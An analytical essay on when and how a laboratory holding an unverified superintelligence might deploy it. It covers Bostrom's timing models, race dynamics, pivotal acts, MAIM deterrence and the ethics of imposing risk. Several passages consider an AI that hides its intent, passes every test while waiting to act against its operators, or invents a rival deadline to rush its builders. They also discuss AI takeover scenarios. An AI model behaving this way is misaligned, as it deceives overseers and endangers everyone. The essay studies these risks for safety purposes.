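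The 0.75 points measure the harm of delaying all the benefits at once. Delaying the chip machine does much less harm, because faster chips don't cure anyone by themselves. While the staff wait, they could also use the system for safer medical research, as when GPT-5 chose recipes for Ginkgo's tiny wells. If that saved lives, each further year of waiting would do less harm.

### Bostrom's timing paper

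Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A patient who postpones the operation might get a better surgeon, but might also die while waiting. Bostrom considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if

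(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends on an extraordinary medical benefit. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years of life to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Since people can also wait, he adds safety research that steadily reduces the risk. The best time to wait is then

(1 ÷ *r*) × ln(*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁))

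Here *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk today: 5% | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% | Risk today: 80% |
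|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when risk is high and progress is fairly slow. A short wait is enough when progress is very fast, and waiting achieves nothing without progress.

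Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in stages. With a risk of 20 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the best wait in the basic model is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people care less about benefits in the distant future. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, they should launch at once. If they also value each extra year less as their lives get longer, they should wait 1.1 years, when the risk of killing everyone would be 17.9 per cent.

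The assumed death rate can matter even more. Bostrom assumes that 1 in 40 people (2.5 per cent) die each year, more than three times the real figure, because he spreads deaths evenly instead of concentrating them in old age. With a rate of 0.75 per cent, his formula gives a basic wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but his model still makes short delays look much more harmful than they are.

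### Quickly to the capability, slowly after that

Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would develop the capability quickly, then be ready to pause before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it to help them.

In his example, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 per cent for the following year, and 5 per cent or less after that. At these rates, a 20 per cent risk would fall to about 14 per cent after 3.6 months and 10.5 per cent after 1.3 years. If the system already exists, the best time to launch in the model is after those 1.3 years. The rates are assumptions, though it is reasonable to think that people learn more from a real system than from guesses about one.

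Bostrom also considers a policy in which people test the system as they go and use the results to decide when to launch. In his model, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20 per cent of the time. A system that was waiting for an opportunity to cause catastrophe would pass every test, so its results could lead people who followed this policy to launch early.

The staff already have a superintelligent AI, so only the second half of the advice, to pause, applies to them. A contained first use fits that advice quite well, because studying one machine in an enclosure is part of the pause.

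Bostrom warns that a badly organised pause could do harm. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects. Computers could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced abruptly once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He therefore says that his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

### Criticism of the paper

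The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reckless. He objects that Bostrom's earlier work stressed the vast number of people who might live in the future, but this paper leaves them out. Bostrom admits the omission, but Häggström thinks politicians could still take the results as advice. A commenter on the paper's forum version similarly feared that people would quote a narrow calculation as if it supported faster AI development in general. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the analysis the whole of ethics, and that it helps to study one part of a complicated question at a time.

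That is a fair defence of the method, but the table above shows that even a little concern for future generations, which the method omits, could change the recommendation from "launch now" to waiting many years.

Häggström also doubts that people want what the models assume, because he thinks most would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom partly allows for this by giving later years less value, but he based the size of that reduction on research into ordinary health choices, which may not apply to lives of 1,400 years. Häggström's other main complaint, that Bostrom never mentions consent, is about who may take the risk rather than when to take it.

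### How a rival changes the calculation

Waiting makes a launch safer only if nobody less careful launches first. Suppose the staff's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe now, and a year's work would halve that. A rival's system would have a 20 per cent chance. If the staff expect to stay ahead for the whole year, they should wait. If *q* is the chance that the rival launches first, the risk from waiting is

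(1 − *q*) × 5% + *q* × 20%

This is less than 10 per cent provided *q* is below one third. If they also count a year's ordinary deaths, the limit is a little under 30 per cent.

The result depends on how careful the rival is. If the rival's system were no riskier than the staff's is today, waiting could not increase the risk of catastrophe. The staff might therefore gain more by sharing their safety methods with the rival than by trying to stay ahead of it.

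The calculation also assumes that launching first stops the rival. If the rival launches anyway, hurrying raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 24 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) to 28 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). So the safety argument for hurrying depends on using the lead to restrain the rival, which has its own risks.

Bostrom compares ways to pause and finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says today's leads are a few months at most, and it is unclear who is ahead. A lead of 3.6 months would cover only the first and most productive part of the research he describes.

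A short delay could matter more than it seems to if growth keeps speeding up. When production doubles once a year, a rival that is six weeks ahead produces about 8 per cent more. In a conversation introduced in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for production doubling every week. A rival six weeks ahead would then produce 64 times as much (2⁶). Two countries on the same path, six weeks apart, could be almost equal for years before the gap suddenly became decisive. This is speculative, but the possibility could make a leader reluctant to give up even a few weeks.

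### The debate on pacing in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI abilities to improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that he gave two reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and some had recently acted outside their assigned tasks, most prominently in the attack on Hugging Face.

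Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. He added that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", but that progress should be slower than it could be because safeguards are costly (Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*). He also wrote that no competitive pressure within America could justify recklessness (Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*). That statement did not cover pressure from China, which was President Trump's main concern. Trump answered that the government already had enough power over AI companies, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*). China objected to the essay's call for continued limits on its access to advanced AI technology, which Amodei had made in a different part of the essay.

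David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thought pacing was too weak and called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on developing the most advanced AI. The investor Michael Burry dismissed the pacing proposal as self-serving, because a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors.

Amodei published a second part on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it better from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months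 apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that starts with a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, as UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

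A sceptical programmer points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that outsiders can't check the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The programmer still believes there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The article also cites Amodei's estimate that Anthropic gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

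These delays show that a leading company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, but they are short by Bostrom's standards. At his assumed rates, 14 days of research on a finished model would reduce a 20 per cent risk to about 19 per cent, and 90 days to about 15 per cent. The waiting periods also do not cover the staff's problem, because they restrict only the use of a new model to build better models. A laboratory could obey them and still build a machine that the model had designed.

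### Going in steps when time is short

Barstad's advice to go one step at a time applies even to a team that thinks it has only days or weeks. Many of his early steps happen on computers, where a superintelligence could work very quickly. It might write a simulator in an hour, leaving the team a few days to check it. The team would have to skip slow tests, such as watching a part for ten years, and allow only designs it could judge safe without them.

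Staff deciding whether to build a machine that an AI system has proposed should check that the deadline is real. An untrustworthy system that wanted the machine built would have a good reason to tell them that a rival was about to act. If the only evidence for the rival's progress comes from the system, the staff don't know whether they need to hurry.

Suppose they confirm that a rival will launch within three weeks and is equally likely to do so on any day. As before, their own machine has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 20 per cent chance, and whoever launches first stops the other. A two-day test would detect half of all dangerous machines. If they run it, and let the rival launch if their machine fails, the total risk falls from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. The test would be worth running if it took less than six days.

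## Using the first physical capability to stop rivals

Hurrying makes people safer only if the laboratory that gets ahead then restrains its rivals. A pivotal act would stop all of those rivals from deploying a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky thinks humanity won't survive without one. If he's right, the laboratory's staff should use their superintelligence's first big physical job for a pivotal act rather than for making faster chips.

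### The case for a pivotal act

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several groups will soon have AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.
2. One careless deployment by any of them is enough.
3. Persuasion, laws and treaties won't hold all of them back in time.
4. So the first careful group to have such a system must use it to stop the rest.

The danger grows with the number of groups. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance a year of making a fatal mistake. One group has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one for five years (0.98⁵), but the chance that ten groups all avoid one is 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰). A pivotal act would bring the number of groups back to one. Making every group ten times more careful would work just as well in this example (0.998⁵⁰ is also about 90 per cent), but the third premise implies that nobody could persuade them all to do it.

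In the 2021 discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky expected, at best, a period of three months to two years in which very few groups had AGI and could still agree not to push it to a dangerous level. He also argued that an act to stop rivals would need an AI, because if people could do it unaided, they could do it now, and he knew of no such act.

His usual example is to build self-copying nanomachines, release them into the open air and use them only to melt the world's GPUs, the processors that run most advanced AI. He says this isn't his plan. He uses it, like the identical strawberries, to show how much power the job would take. He also thinks any real pivotal act would be about as far outside acceptable politics as this one. He had a safer act in mind but didn't say what it was.

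Bombing every chip factory wouldn't meet his standard, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation. One reader thought the standard was too strict, because if catastrophe is between six months and two years away, ten extra years would give people five to twenty times as long to solve alignment.

### Why it puts a dangerous task first

The nanomachines would have to copy themselves, reach every country, identify the right chips and melt them without hurting anyone. They would also have to stay active to destroy new ones. Chip designers could study how the machines identified chips and disguise their next processors. People could also run AI on ordinary processors, though less efficiently, so the machines might have to destroy more and more of the computers that hospitals and banks depend on.

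This is a worse first task than the chip machine. Its effects reach the whole world, nobody could undo them, and the product is certain to copy itself.

The staff also couldn't carry out the plan in small steps. They could let the nanomachines melt a few chips in a sealed room, but that wouldn't show what the machines would do in a forest or a crowded street. Melting the first data centre outside would warn every rival. The staff would therefore have to go from a sealed room to the whole planet in one step, and clean trials justify only much smaller steps. Even the chip machine's 500 trials, at one a day, would take up about two thirds of the longest period that Yudkowsky expects.

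If the system has been waiting for an opportunity to act against its operators, using it to stop rivals would provide an excellent one. Yudkowsky wrote, "There are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop everyone else. Another writer added that an AI able to disrupt every other laboratory's plans could also disrupt those of the laboratory that runs it.

So the conclusion also requires that the group can trust its system with the job, a premise missing from the list. Yudkowsky agrees, since he wants people to align the AI that performs the act. The staff have an unverified system, so they couldn't safely act on his argument yet, even if they accepted the rest of it.

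After a successful pivotal act, the team would still have to deal with governments. A reader asked Yudkowsky whether the nearest authorities would arrest the team and seize its AI. He replied that a team with such nanomachines could credibly threaten to melt other things too. He also didn't see how any present AI company or its government would knowingly agree to a pivotal act. A team that holds off governments this way has more or less taken over the world, even if it didn't intend to. The team might also still be in a hurry if some of its members wanted to launch a more powerful system.

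### Barstad's version

Barstad reached a similar view in his unfinished draft on real-world action. He thought there might be very strong strategic and moral reasons to avoid a world with many separately controlled superintelligences. He feared wars that could kill everyone, an enormous waste of resources, and suffering on an unprecedented scale. He argued that if careful teams never used their AI, less careful teams would eventually use theirs.

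He suggested disabling all the world's nuclear weapons as one place to start using a superintelligence strategically. He would do this after consulting a council of separate AI systems, and probably after the new computers. He wanted the resulting society to have checks and balances, including voting. Elsewhere in the draft, he suggested merging the leading AI developers into one organisation, which would reduce the number of rivals without attacking any of them.

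Disabling nuclear weapons wouldn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, so it isn't a pivotal act by itself. But it would remove some countries' main way to retaliate against a pivotal act, and those countries would probably see it as the start of an attack. Partial success could be especially dangerous, because an AI that disabled 99 per cent of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would leave about 120 in the hands of frightened governments.

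### Critch's objections

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) set out to refute the argument after meeting at least a dozen people who meant it seriously. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one project probably will if the world lets them all continue. But he doesn't think it follows that an AI developer should shut down its rivals by force, whether by hacking them, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, running media campaigns against them or threatening them.

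He thinks much of the harm would come from the intention itself, years before anyone could carry it out. If a laboratory plans to disable its competitors, word will get out as employees change jobs. The competitors will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and will take more risks to get there first. Other organisations will stop cooperating with the laboratory. Employees who question the plan will look disloyal. If the team ever gets the power they wanted, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before someone stops them.

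In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that the laboratory would have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive would then have to worry that one of them might steal a copy of the AI and use it to pursue their own idea of the greater good.

Critch would rather have developers show outsiders what their systems can do, well before anyone has AGI. Influential people who had doubted the danger might then support regulation. He wants humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

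Critch also distinguishes a pivotal act from a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse devices shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company could design the devices, and different governments could install them in their own territories. Critch admits that this would be very hard to coordinate, but he thinks it would still be safer because the change would come in pieces and nobody would have to fear that a single laboratory would transform the world on its own.

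### Replies to Critch

In a reply to *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, John Wentworth objected that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were worse than those of getting every major government to act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the harm done by planning it.

Others doubted that evidence would persuade governments. They pointed out that even after the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for the dangerous kind, but he didn't ban it. Another commenter objected that saying what humanity should do is not a plan.

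Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening than melting GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. He said someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what they would do to countries that refused. He suspected that a full description would involve something like a world dictatorship, and said he deliberately used the frightening example of melting GPUs to be honest about what such plans require.

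Other readers found technical problems. A simple device with fixed software can be almost impossible to hack, but a system that recognises rogue AI would have to process a lot of information and receive frequent updates, which would give a clever AI ways to fool it. If the system wrongly detected rogue AI in another country's data centre, it would attack that country for no reason.

Yudkowsky's reply is a good objection to using the immune system as an example, but it does little to weaken Critch's case against secret plans. A frank description of the GPU plan also has to include what rivals would do if they learned of it.

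### What happens if nobody acts

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd, another AI safety researcher, worries about what happens even if people solve the technical problem. He expects the first AGI systems to follow the orders of whoever controls them, partly because people who run AI projects like power. He thinks that if nobody prevents it, more and more people will get systems that can improve themselves, and eventually one of these people will tell a system to hide, build its own factories, become more intelligent and take over.

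Herd thinks whoever attacks first will probably win, which gives ruthless owners of such systems the advantage, because decent ones would hesitate to risk mass destruction. The result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

Herd thinks a pivotal act would be difficult. If AI improves gradually, he expects that the first AGI won't be able to make nanomachines. It would have to sabotage other projects by hacking and then watch for new ones, which could fail or lead to nuclear war. One reader saw a contradiction, because if the first attack wins, a pivotal act should succeed too. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody, so decent people may delay it until it would be even bloodier.

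Whether he's right about attackers depends a lot on the weapons. Eli Tyre, whom Herd cites, argues that the case for striking first holds if AI conflict comes to depend on a weapon that people can develop cheaply or quietly, and that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side. Tyre finds this plausible because an attacker can choose a weapon with those properties.

Herd counts nuclear weapons as evidence against his own fears. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union agree, but the United States never did, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945. Acting on the argument for a pivotal act in 1946 would have risked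 a war that the world has so far avoided without such an act. However, nuclear weapons are hard to make and don't improve themselves, and few countries have them.

After discussing the post with readers, Herd came to hope that the first governments or companies to control AGI would work together to stop it from spreading. They would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits widely to win support, and use their systems to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. This joint action would still be a pivotal act.

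### Rivals who expect an attack

States may act against a leading laboratory before they know what it intends. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a government would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance because success could give the rival overwhelming power and failure could release an AI that nobody controls. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

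*Superintelligence Strategy* describes escalating responses, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. It opposes a race for a monopoly because rivals would notice and respond in these ways. It also opposes relying on a moratorium, arguing that nobody could verify or enforce one.

Suppose a rival government puts its loss from a pivotal act at 100 and its loss from striking the laboratory first, including any retaliation, at 20. If a strike is sure to work, the government does better by striking once it thinks the act is more than 20 per cent likely. If a strike works only half the time, the threshold is 40 per cent. Critch's point about intentions applies to military strikes too. The laboratory may not be planning a pivotal act, but a leaked memo or a few alarming remarks by its staff could push the government's estimate above the threshold.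 A laboratory that expects a strike then has a reason to work in secret and act sooner, which gives the government more reason to strike.

Critics of MAIM, such as the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubt that it would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but it is much harder to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, which step should trigger a response, or whether sabotage would cause more than a short delay. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, threats of sabotage are likely anyway, and the practical task is to make them less dangerous.

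That reply is persuasive about motives, since an industrial lead of only two years could mean four times as many weapons, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work. The staff already have a finished superintelligence, so a rival would have to destroy every copy of it, which is harder than interrupting a training run that needs an enormous data centre.

### Less forcible first uses

One commenter on Critch's post wrote that the more political support a group has, the less powerful an AI it needs to change the world, and that a weaker AI is easier to test and align. The staff could therefore choose a first use that makes cooperation easier.

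**Checking treaties.** Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could help inspect a rival's AI projects, and that countries could share off-switches. An automatic inspector might examine a laboratory's records and report only whether it had broken the rules, so that no trade secrets leaked. But an untrustworthy superintelligence would make a terrible inspector, because one false report could start a war. The staff could instead ask theirs to write a simple inspection program that both countries could read and test. That is how Barstad would use an untrusted system in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*

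**Defending against attack.** A superintelligence could repair insecure software or help design vaccines. A reader of Critch's post thought a leading project might protect people this way while its rivals carried on, and use its lead to stay ahead. The reader later conceded that a careful project spends time on safety and might fall behind. Defence also has to be extremely good if a single failure is fatal. If it stops 99 per cent of attacks and there are 100 a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. Defence works much better against attacks that people can survive and learn from.

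**Speeding up safety research.** Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that the pivotal act could be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than designing nanomachines. He expected the first workable method to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects, and alignment research involves many of them. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed avoiding this problem by having an AGI build accurate, fast-running simulations of human brains, so that thousands of copies of the best thinkers could do the research. People would then have to trust the thinkers who were copied instead of an AI, but somebody would still have to check that the AI had copied them faithfully.

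*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* describes an imaginary company called Magma in nearly the same position as the staff. Magma risks either deploying a dangerous AI itself or holding back while someone less cautious deploys one. The uses of AI it considers include research on safer AI and helping governments and international bodies detect dangerous systems and defend against them, neither of which requires Magma to attack anyone.

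People can try these uses in pieces, which is a practical advantage when the system is unverified. If a software repair turns out badly, they can remove it and stop asking for more. But these uses may be too slow, since better inspections next year won't stop a group that could finish building a dangerous AI next month.

### Which premise matters most

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Critch accepts something close to the first two but rejects the conclusion, because he thinks people have other ways to make the world safe.

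How much treaties and defences must achieve to be the better choice depends on how dangerous the act itself is. Suppose there is an 11 per cent chance that the staff's system is waiting for its opportunity, as there was after the 500 clean trials, and a 10 per cent chance that the act starts a catastrophic war if it isn't. The total risk is then about 20 per cent (0.11 + 0.89 × 0.1). If doing nothing carries a 50 per cent risk, treaties and defences have to remove more than three fifths of it. If the risk is 25 per cent, removing about a fifth is enough. If it is 20 per cent or less, the staff shouldn't attempt the act even if treaties and defences achieve nothing.

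The events of 2026 partly support both sides. After the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress, and Anthropic delayed a training run. This was much like the response to evidence that Critch had hoped for, but the delay was voluntary and lasted weeks. Amodei also said the leading American companies were no more than a few months apart, which is near the short end of Yudkowsky's estimate and leaves little time for a treaty.

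Two rival countries could gather better evidence without building anything dangerous. They could agree to let inspectors look for forbidden training runs, and each could hide a few harmless runs as a test. If the inspectors found nearly all of them within days, the third premise would look much weaker. If they kept missing them, it would be hard to argue that a treaty could hold for even two years.

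## Consent, authority and responsibility

The staff would put billions of people at risk without their consent if they used their superintelligence to stop rivals, and perhaps even if they only sold the chips. Häggström complained that Bostrom's paper on timing never mentions consent. The omission matters because a calculation of the best time to launch doesn't show that anyone is entitled to launch.

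The staff can't ask eight billion people for permission, and if a single refusal could stop them, they could never build anything. Nearly everything people do, from driving to lighting a fire, puts somebody else at some risk. People therefore can't have a right to be free of all risk from others, and the staff need another way to tell which risks they may impose.

### A risk that everyone shares

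Suppose the new chips would speed up medical research enough to give nine people in ten an extra year of healthy life. The other tenth would gain nothing, because the medicines wouldn't reach them. The machine also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. People have about 40 years left on average, so this risk shortens their expected lives by 0.04 years, or about 15 days.

On the expected-benefit view, the staff should add up everyone's likely gains and losses and choose the option with the best total. The average gain is 0.9 years and the average loss is 0.04, so they should build the machine, though counting future generations could change the answer. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* describes a standard objection. If only the total matters, a big enough advantage to one person can justify any harm to another, and endangering a stranger is no worse than endangering yourself for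 the same purpose. Here a tenth of humanity would risk death so that other people could have an extra year.

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Under this theory, an action is right if and only if people can justify it to everyone. To choose between options, they compare the strongest complaint that any one person would have under each, without adding up different people's complaints. So they should save one person from death rather than any number of people from a mild headache.

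Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, measures complaints *ex ante*, before anyone knows the outcome. If a life in full health is worth 10 and one with a paralysed leg 8, the riskier vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child (0.999 × 10), so it is the better choice for all of them.

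On the opposing *ex post* view, the complaints that count are the ones people will have afterwards. If all the children receive the riskier vaccine, about a thousand will die, and each of them will have lost far more than the use of a leg, so doctors should choose the other vaccine. Scanlon originally took this view, but Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick.

By Frick's method, the staff may build the chip machine, because each person in the unlucky tenth has a complaint worth 15 days of life if it is built, and everyone else has a complaint worth almost a year if it isn't. The staff still couldn't tell the unlucky tenth that the risk was in their interest. A stricter version of the theory allows a risky activity only if nobody can expect to end up worse off. The staff would then have to give each person in the unlucky tenth something worth at least 15 days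 of life, such as access to some of the medicines, which seems fair compensation for the danger.

On the ex post view, the answer depends on whether people would die separately or together. If the chips gave off a poison that killed each person with an independent chance of 1 in 1,000, about eight million people would almost certainly die so that others could gain a year, so the staff shouldn't build the machine. If instead the machine had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and otherwise killed nobody, there would be a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody would have a complaint. Someone who discounts complaints by the chance that anyone will suffer them would then allow it. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, yet this person would accept a risk of extinction but refuse a smaller disaster that humanity could survive. That is a good reason not to rely on the ex post view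 for risks of this kind.

### Ignorance and refusal

Frick's method has its own weakness, because it can turn ignorance into a justification. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You can let him shoot at either the one box made of ordinary glass, which will kill the person inside, or the 25 boxes made of heavy glass, which will disfigure the people inside and lower the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, you should save that person. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. Shooting at the ordinary box then has an expected value of 9.62 for each hostage, against 9.52 for the alternative, so by Frick's method you should let the villain kill whoever is inside. Rüger doesn't understand why opaque glass should make that acceptable.

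The staff could exploit this weakness by not finding out whom their machine would hurt. Suppose its fumes killed only people with a rare gene. Without testing for the gene, the staff could say that everyone faced only a small risk, even though a test would identify the few who were certain to die. Frick's view partly rules this out, because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would be too great a burden to justify, so the staff would have no excuse for skipping a cheap test.

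*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discounts complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know. If the staff's system is already waiting for a chance to harm people, the objective risk may be close to certainty, even if the staff estimated it to be low. This explains why the victims would have such a strong complaint, but the staff couldn't use the objective risk to decide, because they don't know whether the system is waiting.

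Acting in people's interests is different from having their consent. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will has wronged her, even if the expected benefit outweighed the risk. Häggström expects that most people would refuse to gamble their lives on superintelligence, and he may be right. A surgeon can respect one patient's refusal and still operate on the next, but the staff deploying a superintelligence can't exempt individuals from a worldwide risk. The nearest they can come to consent is a decision by institutions that answer to the people at risk.

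Some philosophers would weigh harm more heavily than benefit. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits, both in law and in ordinary moral reasoning. In the chip case, the staff would have to give harm more than about 22 times the weight of benefit before the expected loss outweighed the expected gain, so a moderate priority on avoiding harm wouldn't stop them.

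In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Madeleine Hayenhjelm proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of more damage than people could realistically repair. This principle is much more plausible for damage to a whole society than for every risk of a single death, because applying it to those would forbid driving. It gives the staff a moral reason to work out, before each step, how they would recover from the damage it might cause.

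### When one group is enough

Even well-meaning groups will act too often if any of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. Suppose that building the chip machine would be a disaster, that ten laboratories could each build one, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them builds it is

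1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

With twenty laboratories, it would be 88 per cent. Nobody in this example is selfish, but the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone, and it is probably the one that has made the largest mistake. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, for example, and it took only one. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting that a few rabbits would do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

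Because of the curse, each group has reason to doubt its own judgement. Suppose the staff are the only group out of ten that wants to build, and each group independently judges correctly nine times in ten. The evidence then favours not building by about 43 million to one (9⁸). Real groups share information and mistakes, so the true ratio would be much lower, but it would still favour the other nine.

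A group can allow for this without talking to the others, by acting only when the benefit looks large. In one model that Bostrom and colleagues use, a lone group should act whenever it estimates a benefit above zero. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is more than 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, only if its estimate is more than the typical error.

Groups that can talk to each other could also vote on whether to go ahead. If the ten laboratories went ahead only when a majority voted to, the chance of their doing so wrongly would fall from 65 per cent to about one in 6,800. But a vote gives much less protection if all ten rely on the same flawed safety report, just as a council of AI systems does if its members share a blind spot.

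Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If the machine is safe, and each of ten groups has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that somebody vetoes it is again 65 per cent. People can reverse a wrong rejection a year later, though the delay does some harm, but they cannot undo a catastrophe. A veto therefore makes more sense for a machine that might copy itself than for a heat sink.

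Lone dissenters have sometimes done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform, and a forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Past societies may also have discouraged dissent so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it.

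Ellsberg is a poor model for the staff. He gave the public information it could use to judge its government, while building the machine would take a decision away from the public. An employee who revealed a secret plan to build it would be more like him.

### Who could give permission

A vote among laboratories would leave out almost everyone at risk. It would also leave out any group that had judged the technology too dangerous and never developed it, which would bias the result towards building it.

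The developers know their system best, but they would profit from it, and nobody elected them. A government can at least claim to act for its citizens, who can sometimes remove it. But people in other countries would share the danger without a vote, and if each government decides for itself, the most optimistic one can go ahead and put everyone at risk. An international body could represent more of the people at risk, though some of its members would be governments that don't represent their own people. It could also be slow, and vetoes could block its decisions, as they often have in the UN Security Council.

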